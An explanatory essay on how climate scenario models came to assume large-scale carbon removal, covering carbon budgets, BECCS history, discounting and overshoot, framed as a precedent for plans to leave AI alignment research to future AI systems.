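# Negative emissions in climate scenarios as a precedent for leaving AI alignment to future AI researchers

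## Carbon budgets, scenario models and carbon removal

Carbon removal, which climate researchers also call "negative emissions", is human activity that takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it durably. From the mid-2000s, researchers who modelled how the world could meet strict climate targets mostly assumed that later generations would remove billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide with technologies that barely existed. Such a plan permits more emissions first and meets its target only if the technology later works. Dyke, Knorr and Watson (2021), in *Why Net Zero Policies Do More Harm than Good*, call this "burn now, pay later". A plan with a similar structure has since appeared in artificial intelligence, in which companies build more capable systems now and those systems later do the research that would make their successors safe.

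Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as unsolved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls automated alignment research, which AI systems largely carry out themselves, a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. How much the climate case can teach about that proposal depends on how the climate plan worked.

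### Why warming follows total emissions

Oceans and plants absorb a little over half of the carbon dioxide people emit, and much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, whereas methane breaks down within a decade or so. The warming carbon dioxide causes therefore depends mainly on the total emitted so far, and very little on when each tonne was emitted.

The relationship between total emissions and warming is close to a straight line because two effects happen to roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, because the carbon dioxide already there absorbs much of the radiation that the new tonne could have absorbed. But as total emissions rise, oceans and land take up a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air. After emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, but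 the delayed warming of the deep ocean roughly offsets this, so the temperature stays about level.

In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate for the slope of the line of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which corresponds to about 1.1°C of warming at the best estimate.

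Reading the same line in the other direction gives a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit for a given limit on warming. Suppose warming is 0.3°C below the chosen limit, and scientists expect methane and other influences to add 0.1°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the remaining 0.2°C leaves a budget of about 440 billion tonnes. At the low and high ends of the IPCC's range for warming per tonne, the budget would be about 740 billion or 320 billion tonnes. Scientists therefore attach a probability to every budget. At the start of 2026, the budget for an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C was about 130 billion tonnes, a little over three years of emissions at the 2025 rate.

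Continued emissions eventually exhaust any carbon budget. To hold the temperature steady at any level, the world has to reach net zero, where removals balance the carbon dioxide people still emit. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) finds that emission cuts supply at least 80% of the effort to reach net zero in cost-effective scenarios that fit the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. Removal supplies the remainder, because some emissions are very hard to eliminate. Even Dyke and colleagues, who think the idea of net zero has done harm, accept a small role for removal in offsetting remaining emissions from aviation and cement, though they object to assuming removal on a vast scale.

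The IPCC also defines the carbon budget in terms of net emissions, meaning emissions minus removals. A tonne that someone removes in 2080 therefore makes room for a tonne that someone else emits in 2030. If the budget were a limit on gross emissions, no later technology could enlarge it.

### How carbon removal works

Edwards and colleagues set conditions for what counts as carbon removal, according to a *Q&A* (2026) by the climate news site Carbon Brief. The carbon dioxide must come from the atmosphere, the storage must last for decades or more, and the uptake must be additional to what nature does unaided. A coal-fired power station that captures and buries its own carbon dioxide therefore removes none from the atmosphere. Its carbon came out of the ground, so the station has only cut its emissions.

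Removal methods divide into conventional ones, which use forests, soils and wood products, and novel ones, which engineers have only begun to deploy.

Planting forests is the main conventional method. Growing trees take up carbon dioxide and store the carbon in wood, roots and soil. It stays there only as long as the forest stands, and fire, disease or logging can return it to the air.

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) also starts with plants, which take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow. Operators burn the crop or turn it into fuel, sell the energy, capture the carbon dioxide released and pump it underground. This lowers the amount of carbon dioxide in the air as long as growing and transporting the crop releases less than is buried. Growing the crop takes a great deal of land.

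In direct air capture, fans blow air over a chemical that binds carbon dioxide. Operators then heat the chemical to release the gas in concentrated form, ready for underground storage. The method uses no plants and takes far less land than BECCS, but it needs a lot of energy because carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air.

Biochar is the simplest of the novel methods. Producers heat plant waste with very little oxygen until it becomes a kind of charcoal, which decays much more slowly than the waste would have. Farmers usually mix it into soil.

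Edwards and colleagues collected cost estimates for carbon removal that range from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne. Carbon Brief points out that BECCS and biochar compete for the same plant material, so adding up the potential of each method would overstate the total. Conventional methods account for nearly all of the 2.2 billion tonnes now removed each year.

The effect of carbon removal on the climate depends on when it happens. While emissions are high, removal slightly reduces the net total. At net zero, it cancels the emissions that remain. After that, emissions can become net-negative, meaning that people remove more carbon dioxide in a year than they emit, and the temperature can slowly fall. The plan that critics attack relies most heavily on net-negative emissions.

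### What the models take in and return

An integrated assessment model is a computer model that links the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. *What are IAMs*, from the modellers' association IAMC, distinguishes two classes. Cost-benefit models are small and simplified, and economists use them to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Process-based models are much larger and represent power generation, fuels and farmland explicitly. The scenarios that brought carbon removal into climate policy came from process-based models, and "integrated assessment model" below means one of these.

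Modellers start by entering many assumptions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018) lists population, economic growth, the cost of each technology, the supply of fossil fuels and the way diets and transport change as people grow richer. Another is how quickly industry can build low-carbon technologies, which the economist Valentina Bosetti, who has worked on IPCC reports, calls critical. The parts of the model then exchange results. For example, a rise in energy demand in the economic part raises fuel prices in the energy part, and the higher prices then reduce demand.

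Many of the models then search for the cheapest way to meet a target. The typical objective, as the annex on modelling methods in the IPCC's 2022 report on emission cuts sets out, is the lowest total discounted cost of the system, where discounting marks down future costs against present ones. (Some models maximise economic welfare instead.) Modellers usually impose the climate target as a carbon budget. In its simplest form the problem looks like this:

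*Minimise:* the sum, over all years, of each year's discounted cost.

*Subject to:* the sum, over all years, of emissions minus removals ≤ the carbon budget.

The second line limits a sum without specifying dates, so a solution can have early emissions and late removals as long as the total is within the limit by the end.

Some models have perfect foresight, meaning they solve every period of the century together. They treat a carbon removal plant assumed for 2070 as no less certain than a wind farm in 2030. Other models solve one period at a time, without information about later ones. Carbon Brief describes these as better suited to studying delay, because early mistakes lock in emissions and raise the later cost of meeting the target.

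The output is a scenario, one modelled course of emissions over the century. It shows how much coal, wind power or BECCS the world uses in each period, what happens to farmland and forests, and what the whole programme costs. Most of these models leave out the economic damage from climate change, so a hotter mid-century adds nothing to the cost they minimise. They also leave out many of the social and political forces that determine whether anyone builds the plants.

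A scenario therefore shows the cheapest route to the target if governments act together and if the assumptions about population growth, the cost of BECCS and how fast it can expand all hold. A workshop report by the IPCC (2023) describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The modeller Detlef van Vuuren made the same point to Carbon Brief, adding that they are not blueprints for policymakers either.

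The distinction is easy to lose, partly because modellers' questions have changed. In the 1990s they mostly asked what would happen to the climate under a given course of emissions. Later they mostly started from a temperature limit and asked how the world could stay within it. Kate Dooley and colleagues, whom Carbon Brief quotes, argue that this change gave the models considerable authority over climate policy. When the limit is an input, every scenario published as meeting 1.5°C meets it by construction. Such a scenario shows that a route exists under its assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are to hold. A reader who sees only the final temperature may not notice which assumptions the result most depends on.

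### How removal enlarges a budget

Carbon removal allows a scenario to emit more than its carbon budget and still meet it later. If the budget is 500 billion tonnes and the world emits 700 billion tonnes on the way to zero, later generations would have to remove 200 billion to bring the net total back to 500. The table compares this case with two others, using the best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes and counting only the warming from these emissions.

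| Case | Emitted (billion tonnes) | Removed later (billion tonnes) | Net total (billion tonnes) | Warming at the peak | Warming at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts alone | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.23°C | 0.23°C |
| Removal works | 700 | 200 | 500 | 0.32°C | 0.23°C |
| Removal fails | 700 | 0 | 700 | 0.32°C | 0.32°C |

If emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year, roughly the present level, and fall in a straight line, they must reach zero in 25 years to keep the total to 500 billion tonnes, or in 35 years to keep it to 700 billion. The prospect of removing the extra 200 billion tonnes therefore adds ten years and makes the annual cuts almost a third smaller from the first year.

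In the case where removal works, warming passes the limit by about 0.09°C before coming back. This is called overshoot, which means exceeding a temperature limit for a time with the intention of returning below it. Removal does not have to involve overshoot. If the 200 billion tonnes had been removed while emissions were still falling, the net total could have stayed within 500 billion. But avoiding overshoot of 1.5°C is mostly no longer possible, because scientists expect emissions to push warming past that limit within the next decade. Carbon Brief reports that the world can now meet the target only "from above".

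This calculation makes removal look easier than it would be. Taking 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air over 40 years means removing 5 billion tonnes a year, more than double what people remove today, and net-negative emissions require this on top of whatever removal is needed to cancel remaining emissions. The calculation also assumes that removing a tonne has an equal and opposite effect to emitting one. The IPCC assesses that a removal could lower the amount in the air by up to 10% less than an equal emission raised it, because oceans and land release some carbon dioxide as the amount in the air falls. Undoing 200 billion tonnes of emissions might therefore take about 220 billion tonnes of removal. There is little evidence on how well the straight-line relationship between total emissions and warming holds once net emissions turn negative. Some effects also do not reverse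 on any useful timescale. Sea level rise, for example, would take centuries to millennia to reverse, even under large net-negative emissions.

These corrections assume that removal happens. The larger uncertainty is which of the last two rows of the table will occur. The two rows have identical emissions every year until large-scale removal is due to begin. By then the 700 billion tonnes are in the air or the oceans, and the years when slower emission cuts saved money have passed.

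## From emergency backstop to planning assumption

The damage from a failure of carbon removal would depend on its role in the plan. A backstop is an option that people prepare for an emergency, and the main plan can meet its target without it. A planning assumption is something the main plan needs, so if it never arrives, the plan misses its target even if everything else goes as planned.

In the earlier example, where the world emits 700 billion tonnes against a budget of 500 billion, removal is a planning assumption. The same removal plants, able to remove 200 billion tonnes, would be a backstop if the world emitted only 500 billion and built them in case the climate proved more sensitive than expected.

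The test applies to a particular plan. Even if that plan fails without carbon removal, its target may still be reachable, because a planner who learns early that the technology will not arrive can draw up another plan. That becomes harder with every year of emissions.

The researchers who first proposed BECCS for climate policy described it as a backstop. Within about a decade it had become a planning assumption in most scenarios that met the 2°C target.

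### From paper mills to climate insurance

In 2000 Kenneth Möllersten, a PhD student at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, was looking for cheap ways to cut emissions from Sweden's pulp and paper industry. He and his supervisor noticed that research on carbon capture and storage dealt almost entirely with fossil fuels. A pulp mill runs largely on wood, so a mill that captured and buried its carbon dioxide would take more out of the air than it put in. As he recalled in Carbon Brief's *How BECCS became climate change's 'saviour' technology* (2016), he pictured the mill selling electricity, heat and negative emissions. The negative emissions would be sold to companies trading credits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited richer countries' emissions.

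Möllersten presented the idea in Cambridge in April 2001. Michael Obersteiner of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, was in the audience. Governments and scientists had accepted 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air as the climate target, and Obersteiner thought they had done so only because integrated assessment models could not get below it. An industrial process that removed carbon dioxide on a large scale would let the models reach lower levels. The two men wrote a short paper with colleagues in two weeks, and *Science* published it later that year.

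Obersteiner, Azar and colleagues argued in *Managing Climate Risk* (2001) that nobody could know in advance which concentration of greenhouse gases was safe, so a strategy that aimed at one fixed level was fragile. If damage turned out far worse than expected, the world would need technologies that could remove the gases quickly, and BECCS was the most promising. They listed such technologies under "backstop risk measures".

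A longer IIASA report with the same title (Obersteiner, Azar and colleagues, 2001) developed the idea by comparing removal capacity to a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. The option protects its owner if the market price collapses, but the owner pays for it whether or not that happens. Removal capacity would protect against a climate disaster in the same way. Because the technology takes years to develop, governments would have to pay for it before they knew whether they needed it, and they would also have to cut emissions promptly. The report also explains that an ordinary cost calculation would undervalue this insurance because it uses the average expected loss, whereas insurance is worth buying for the rare cases that are much worse than average.

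By the test above, this is a backstop, but the 2001 texts did not treat BECCS as one throughout. The *Science* paper closes by calling for increasing deployment of BECCS. Its headline figure, which the researchers obtained by applying BECCS to existing model scenarios, is more than 500 billion tonnes of carbon over the century (about 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide). The longer report describes the capacity for insurance as a "free good" that comes with using BECCS as an ordinary way to cut emissions. Ordinary use would build know-how and supply chains, but a plant that the main plan already relies on would not be spare capacity in an emergency.

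### How a scenario with removal became a benchmark

Modelling teams took up BECCS around 2005 in response to new findings in climate science. Among the first were a Swedish group under Christian Azar, a co-author of the 2001 paper, and the Dutch IMAGE modelling group, where Detlef van Vuuren was a leading figure. Until then, the lowest scenarios had aimed at about 550 parts per million, counting all greenhouse gases as if they were carbon dioxide, and modellers had assumed that this level was consistent with 2°C. New estimates of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases suggested that it gave an even chance at best of staying within that limit, so policymakers who wanted better odds needed lower scenarios.

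The Dutch group supplied them in 2007. In *Stabilizing greenhouse gas concentrations at low levels*, van Vuuren, den Elzen and colleagues modelled paths to 650, 550 and 450 parts per million. Moving from the highest of these to the lowest raised the chance of staying within 2°C from 0–10% to 20–70%, and raised the cost from 0.2% to 1.1% of cumulative world economic output. They also modelled a path to 400, but only "subject to specific assumptions". The two lowest paths became known as the 2.9 and 2.6 scenarios, after their radiative forcing in 2100, which is the extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre. Of the two, only the 2.6 scenario had negative emissions.

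In September 2007 the IPCC brought more than 130 scientists, officials and other users of scenarios to Noordwijkerhout in the Netherlands to agree on a few benchmark paths, which climate modellers around the world would simulate for its next major report. The modellers' association IAMC had proposed the 2.9 scenario as the lowest benchmark, but many participants wanted 2.6. *Report of 2.6 Versus 2.9 Watts/m2 RCPP Evaluation Panel* (Weyant, Azar and colleagues, 2009) sets out the reasons. The lower scenario widened the range of futures that climate modellers could study. Its emissions in 2050, 7.6 billion tonnes against 12.8 billion, fitted better with the reductions that politicians were discussing. Its net-negative emissions also interested researchers, who wanted to know how oceans and forests behave when the carbon dioxide in the air falls. Scientific interest is a good reason to simulate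 a scenario, but it isn't evidence that anyone can carry it out.

At the time, no other model of the same type had reproduced the scenario, and some participants had doubts about how IMAGE represented BECCS. The IMAGE team itself warned against using the scenario until the team had checked the inputs. Climate modellers expected the simulated climates of 2.6 and 2.9 to be almost indistinguishable. The meeting therefore chose 2.6 conditionally, with 2.9 as the fallback, and the IAMC appointed a panel to decide.

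The panel required the scenario to be technically sound and to be reproduced by at least two other teams. The IAMC told those teams to use their standard assumptions, include bioenergy and carbon capture, and leave out geoengineering, severe economic collapse and dramatic changes in diet. Three teams reproduced the scenario. Their agreement showed that the result did not depend on a quirk of IMAGE. But all of them had BECCS available, so their agreement gave no evidence that anyone could build BECCS on the scale required.

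The IMAGE and MESSAGE teams had meanwhile run a test very close to this section's in a study for the European Commission, which the panel attached to its report. They examined whether each target could be met without BECCS, and found that the 2.9 target remained attainable at a higher cost but the 2.6 target was no longer attainable. The modellers thus knew and had reported by 2009 that the lowest benchmark depended on BECCS.

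The panel approved the 2.6 scenario and strongly recommended that anyone using it include a full description of its technological and institutional challenges. Two co-chairs of the meeting's steering committee then wrote to the IPCC, confirming the choice of 2.6 but making "no judgment" on the panel's other conclusions (Moss and Elgizouli 2009, *Report from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium Expert Group regarding RCP3-PD*). The panel's report was public, but its recommendation did not become a condition of using the scenario.

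### From one scenario to most of them

Over the next few years, most other teams added removal to their models to reach the same level. Of the 116 scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report that were consistent with staying below 2°C, 101 needed net-negative emissions worldwide in the second half of the century (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, *Betting on negative emissions*, 2014).

That is the source of a much-repeated figure. Lenzi (2018), in *The ethics of negative emissions*, writes that removal is included in around 87% of the IPCC's 2°C scenarios and 100% of its 1.5°C scenarios. The 87% is 101 divided by 116, so strictly it is the share with net-negative emissions. Scenarios can include removal without reaching net-negative emissions, so the share of 2°C scenarios with some removal is at least 87%, and probably higher.

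Obersteiner regards this outcome as a misuse of his idea. He told Carbon Brief that the 2001 paper had offered BECCS in case of "bad news from the climate system", such as abrupt change. He said governments should have planned to meet an ambitious target without it, while preparing for its possible use by planting and regrowing forests on a large scale. Modellers had instead put it into their regular scenarios. He blamed the models' deterministic design, in which each run computes a single future.

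The model plans for a single future, so it has no emergencies to prepare for. BECCS either works in that future or does not, and if it works, leaving it idle only makes the plan more expensive. The model therefore uses capacity that a cautious planner would hold in reserve. To keep BECCS as a backstop, modellers would have had to make the program choose today's emissions before it had any information on whether BECCS would work. Researchers knew how to build uncertainty into such calculations. Van Vuuren, den Elzen and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Yohe and colleagues, which found that allowing for later information about the climate can favour fairly early cuts because they leave more options open. Most scenarios in the IPCC's reports did not account for uncertainty in this way.

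### The five phases of McLaren and Markusson

McLaren and Markusson (2020) think BECCS repeated an older pattern. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* divides the history of climate policy since about 1990 into five phases. In each phase, governments and scientists expressed the target in a new form, and new technologies were promised as a way to meet it.

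| Phase and main summit | Form of the target | Promised technologies | Position in 2020, according to McLaren and Markusson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations, with no number | Nuclear power, forests and oceans as carbon stores | Little growth in nuclear power for decades; land use a net source of emissions |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage emission cuts | Energy efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture at fossil-fuel power stations | Economic growth had eroded much of the gain from efficiency; carbon capture negligible |
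| Copenhagen, 2009 | Concentrations in parts per million | Carbon capture, then BECCS | Negligible |
| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Carbon budgets | Carbon removal, mostly BECCS | Unproven |
| Paris, 2015 | Temperature limits | More kinds of removal, with reflecting sunlight as a possible next step | Unproven |

They attribute this to models, targets and technologies shaping one another. A technology did well if modellers could represent it easily and it suited the current form of the target, regardless of how much it might help the climate. BECCS met both conditions. McLaren (2020), in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, points out that the models already contained bioenergy and carbon capture, so combining them was fairly simple. The carbon budget, which counts net emissions, then gave removal an obvious use.

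Modellers need only a few numbers to include BECCS in a scenario, as an early calculation shows. David Keith, then at Carnegie Mellon University, arrived at BECCS independently of the Europeans and published what he called a "crude engineering analysis" in 2001. He put the cost of electricity from BECCS at $17 per gigajoule, against about $8 for average electricity. Each gigajoule from BECCS would remove 55 kilograms of carbon, whereas the average American gigajoule emitted 47. Switching to BECCS would therefore cost an extra $9 per gigajoule and lower net emissions by 102 kilograms of carbon, which comes to about $90 per tonne of carbon, or $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In the same article, Keith wrote that he did not expect large-scale use of energy crops to bring environmental and social benefits, a judgement that is much harder to enter in a model than these figures.

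In McLaren and Markusson's account, each technology first entered the models as a way to make the target cheaper to meet. Governments then delayed other measures, and the technology became unavoidable. They stress that nobody has to intend the delay. Scientists and modellers can make a promise in good faith, and its effect on policy may be clear only in hindsight.

The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence for it is loose. The national examples come mainly from the United Kingdom, and McLaren and Markusson acknowledge that the elements they trace do not move closely together. The mechanism fits the first phase poorly, because models around 1990 were too crude to assess particular technologies and so probably did not drive the choice of nuclear power. The list of promises also leaves out solar power. The 2009 panel thought it unlikely that wind, solar and modern bioenergy would expand tenfold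 within a decade, yet the world's solar capacity grew more than twentyfold between 2009 and 2019. A promised technology can fail for decades, as carbon capture did, but it can also grow faster than modellers expect. The history is a reason to doubt promises that a plan depends on, but it is weaker evidence of how often such promises fail.

### Did the models cause the reliance?

Rising emissions are the obvious alternative explanation. By 2014 emissions from fossil fuels and cement were about 65% above their 1990 level, according to Fuss and colleagues, and each year used up more of the budget. McLaren and Markusson accept that, as emissions kept rising, later removal was almost the only way to make the models reach the desired targets. The 2007 IMAGE paper similarly notes that the world had already passed the lowest concentration targets, or would very soon, so any path to them had to overshoot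 them and come back down.

Fuss and colleagues also report evidence from Earth system models, which simulate how the air, land and oceans exchange carbon and contain no economics. In a comparison of ten such models, two-thirds needed net-negative emissions after 2050 to follow the 2.6 benchmark. However, BECCS had produced that benchmark's falling concentrations in IMAGE. The comparison therefore shows what that path requires, but not whether every path to 2°C requires net-negative emissions.

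For 2°C, there were other paths. The 2.9 scenario had no negative emissions and, by the estimate in the European Commission study, about an even chance of meeting the target. The same study gave 2.6 a chance of 50–95%. Choosing 2.6 meant better odds if BECCS became available, but the plan could not succeed without it. The finding that 2.6 was unattainable without BECCS also depended on which other measures the models could use. A large change in diets, for example, would have cut methane and freed land for forests, but the IAMC had ruled it out of the replication exercise. Even in 2014, 15 of the 116 scenarios for 2°C had no net-negative emissions. Rising emissions explain the reliance on removal much better for 1.5°C, where every scenario that Lenzi counts used it.

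Tighter targets and rising emissions therefore opened a gap, which the models filled with BECCS. Without it, more of the runs would have returned no solution, much as Obersteiner found when the models of 2001 could not go below 450 parts per million. Governments would have learned from those failed runs that the target needed faster emissions cuts, or bigger changes in how people live, than modellers thought plausible. Instead, the published scenarios kept the target within reach on paper.

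Van Vuuren's own group urged caution as the scenarios multiplied. Van Vuuren, Deetman and colleagues (2013) called for an early assessment of whether BECCS would be available, because near-term decisions have long-lasting consequences. In 2016, van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that by far the most important question was what decision-makers should do with scenarios that mostly relied on removal. They could follow the scenarios and risk locking in higher greenhouse gas concentrations if the technology did not emerge, or they could keep their options open by cutting emissions even faster in the near term, although the scenarios with BECCS were already ambitious. Faster cuts would have made BECCS a backstop again, but they became more expensive with every year of delay.

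## Why cost-minimising models postpone emission cuts

A scenario can delay emission cuts even if no modeller favours delay. A program that searches for the cheapest way to meet a climate target will postpone cuts if it discounts future costs, if the target applies only at the end of the century, and if carbon removal is certain to become available at a known price. Most of the scenarios that relied on BECCS combined all three conditions. Modellers have since varied each condition to measure its effect.

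### A removal in 45 years against a cut today

Discounting converts a future cost into its present equivalent. If a cost of C dollars falls due in n years and the discount rate is r, then:

*Present cost* = C ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

The usual justification for discounting future costs is that money can be invested. Someone who invests $22 at 5% a year has about $200 after 45 years, so a $200 bill due then is no harder to pay than a $22 bill due now.

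Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $200 in 45 years, and a power company could avoid emitting a tonne today for $30. The carbon budget limits only the net total, so either action meets the target, and the model selects the one with the lower present cost.

| Discount rate | Present cost of the $200 removal | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $82 | $30 cut today |
| 3% | $53 | $30 cut today |
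| 4% | $34 | $30 cut today |
| 5% | $22 | Removal later |
| 6% | $15 | Removal later |

The cheaper option changes at a discount rate of about 4.3%, although the cut, the technology and the climate are the same in every row. Like most of the models, the comparison also ignores any harm the tonne does during its 45 years in the air. Waiting is also attractive because owners can keep using the fossil-fuel plants they have already built, as Grant (2021) points out.

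A full model makes this comparison across every year of the century. It moves effort between years until no further move lowers the total, which happens when the last tonne avoided has the same present cost in every year. The carbon price, a charge on each tonne emitted that models use to represent the strength of climate policy, must then rise at the discount rate:

*p(t) = p₀ × eʳᵗ*

Here p₀ is the price today and t is the number of years from now. This is the Hotelling rule, named after Harold Hotelling, whose 1931 work dealt with exhaustible resources such as mines. In climate models, the carbon budget takes the place of the ore. For a given budget, a higher discount rate lowers the starting price and makes it rise faster. Late in the century the price passes the cost of eliminating the last emissions. If removal is available, net emissions then fall below zero, and the removals make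 up for the early excess.

### What a lower discount rate changes

Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, measured this effect in WITCH, a process-based model whose scenarios the IPCC has used. They ran every combination of seven carbon budgets and eight discount rates from 1% to 8%, each without BECCS or direct air capture, with BECCS alone and with both. The model found a solution in 164 of the 168 runs. The results below are for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes between 2011 and 2100, with both removal methods available.

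| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Net-negative emissions, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |
| Year of net zero | 2072 | 2079 |

The third row is their measure of how far the world overshoots the carbon budget before removing the excess. The fall from 46% to 16% means later generations would have about 300 billion fewer tonnes to remove. In the last row, the scenario with stronger early policy reaches net zero seven years later, which it can do because it has emitted less by then. A government that judges scenarios by net-zero date alone would therefore rank these two in the wrong order.

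The discount rate affects overshoot much more when the model can rely on carbon removal later. Each extra percentage point on the rate raised the overshoot by 1.6 points with neither BECCS nor direct air capture, by 5.7 points with BECCS, and by 11.7 points with both. The small effect that remained without either method came from forests.

Which rate is right is partly a moral question. Economists often build the rate from two parts, as WITCH does:

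*r = δ + η × g*

The term δ discounts a cost because it comes later. The second term, ηg, discounts it further because later people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Here g is the growth of consumption and η sets how much that growth counts. WITCH's default values are 1% for δ, 1.5 for η and 1.6% for g, which give a discount rate of 3.4%. A 5% rate with the same η and g would require a δ of 2.6%, which alone would reduce the weight of a cost 45 years away to less than a third.

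Process-based models mostly use discount rates of 5–6%, in line with market interest rates. Emmerling and colleagues recommend 2–3%, about what expert economists suggest in surveys for long-term public decisions. They also note that it is inconsistent to impose a very strict target and then discount at 5%, because in models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, such targets are worthwhile only at low discount rates.

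The best argument for the market rate is that $22 invested now would grow enough to pay the $200 cost of removing a tonne in 2070, but somebody has to invest it, and the models include no such fund. The people who have to remove the tonne in 2070 would face the whole $200, whether or not earlier generations had left them the means to pay. At a 5% discount rate, policy costs as a share of economic output are about four times as high for the generation living in 2080–2110 as for the generation of 2020–2050. At 2–3%, the two generations' shares are roughly equal.

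### A limit that applies only in 2100

A high discount rate can postpone emission cuts only if the target allows it. The usual target does, because it limits total net emissions over the century. Riahi, Bertram and colleagues call this limit an end-of-century budget in *Cost and attainability of meeting stringent climate targets without overshoot*.

Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, isolated the effect by running two models twice for each target. The first run had to meet a radiative forcing target from 2100 onwards. The second had to keep the temperature in every year at or below the first run's 2100 temperature, so both runs ended the century equally warm. In GET-Climate, the more detailed model, a forcing target of 2.6 watts per square metre led to 240 billion tonnes of net-negative emissions in the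 first run and 80 billion in the second. With a stricter target of 2.2, the figures were 400 billion and 170 billion.

Discounting explains most of the gap, but setting targets for forcing rather than warming adds to it. The forcing from a tonne of carbon dioxide fades as oceans and land absorb part of the gas, while the warming it causes stays roughly constant. Cancelling the forcing in 2100 from a tonne emitted now therefore takes only about 0.4 tonnes of removal at that date, whereas cancelling the warming takes a whole tonne. As a result, forcing targets such as the 2.6 benchmark make delay cheaper in the models.

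GET-Climate removed almost the same amount of carbon over the century under the 2.6 target (810 billion tonnes) as under the matching ceiling (800 billion tonnes). The ceiling brought emission cuts forward, and the model still used removal to offset emissions that were costly to eliminate. But BECCS is the only removal method in GET-Climate, and the model caps bioenergy supply, so it may have had little room to add removal. When the team raised that cap by half, the model removed somewhat more carbon under the 2100 target than under the ceiling.

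Strefler, Kriegler and colleagues (2021) found a larger difference in *Alternative carbon price trajectories can avoid excessive carbon removal*, using REMIND, a model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that also includes direct air capture. They argue that modellers had misapplied the Hotelling rule. The rule holds for a stock that can only shrink, but removal refills the carbon budget. A price that keeps rising after net zero therefore pays for removal that the target does not need. The 2025 carbon price was $36 a tonne in their cheapest scenario that never exceeded a 2°C budget, and $23 in the scenario that had to meet the budget only in 2100. Annual removal at the end of the century was almost twice as high in the second scenario.

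The scenario with the lower price cost 0.66% of discounted consumption, against 0.85% for the other. Between 2030 and 2050 it added about 60 million tonnes of annual removal each year, while the other added 115 million. It therefore did less in the early decades to prepare for removal, even though it eventually needed far more.

Researchers still minimise discounted cost under a carbon budget. One method in *Extending Integrated Assessment Model scenarios until 2150 using an emulation Framework* (2025) does so with budgets of minus 400 to minus 600 billion tonnes for 2100–2150, an average net removal of 8 to 12 billion tonnes a year.

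### Certainty about price and scale

In the worked example, the removal costs $200 and is certain to happen. Suppose instead that it has a one in five chance of failing, and that someone would then have to deal with the tonne another way for $1,000. The average cost in 45 years rises to $360, which has a present cost of about $40 at 5%, so the $30 cut is cheaper even at that rate. A 9% chance of failure is enough to make the cut cheaper. If there were no other way to deal with the tonne at any price, an average would not describe the risk properly, a point the 2001 IIASA report made about insurance.

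Most scenarios contain no such chance, and their assumptions about price and scale can differ widely. In WITCH, direct air capture initially costs about $185 a tonne for equipment and $90 for operation, plus energy. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Strefler, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate of $430–570 a tonne, and one of $36 for BECCS. At a 5% discount rate, $36 spent in 45 years has a present cost of $4, and very few emission cuts today are that cheap. WITCH also lets the world add up to a billion tonnes of annual direct air capture capacity every year, nearly half of the carbon dioxide now removed each year by all methods.

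The IPCC's 2022 report on emission cuts concludes that uncertainty about technologies can lead to more near-term action or to less. One reason for less is that low-carbon technologies may turn out cheaper than expected. Planning for robustness, however, does seem to favour faster cuts. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) searches for policies that hold up across many possible states of the world and arrives at stringent ones. This result held under different discount rates, though a sufficiently high rate might weaken it.

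### Runs with little or no removal

Strefler, Bauer and colleagues directly capped annual global carbon dioxide removal in the REMIND model, at levels from zero to 20 billion tonnes, and varied how ambitious climate policy was before 2030. Most scenarios used a carbon budget that gave a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C.

If countries only carried out their Paris pledges until 2030, the model could not limit warming to 2°C without carbon removal. Cutting emissions by 4% a year between 2030 and 2050 was then enough only if the world could also remove 16 billion tonnes a year. (Some countries have managed cuts of 2–3% a year for several years running.) Lowering 2030 emissions to 20% below the pledges, or about 31 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and industry, halved the required removal to 8 billion tonnes a year. Lowering them to 18 billion tonnes reduced it to 2 billion. Limiting warming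 to 1.5°C required at least 8 billion tonnes of removal a year in every case.

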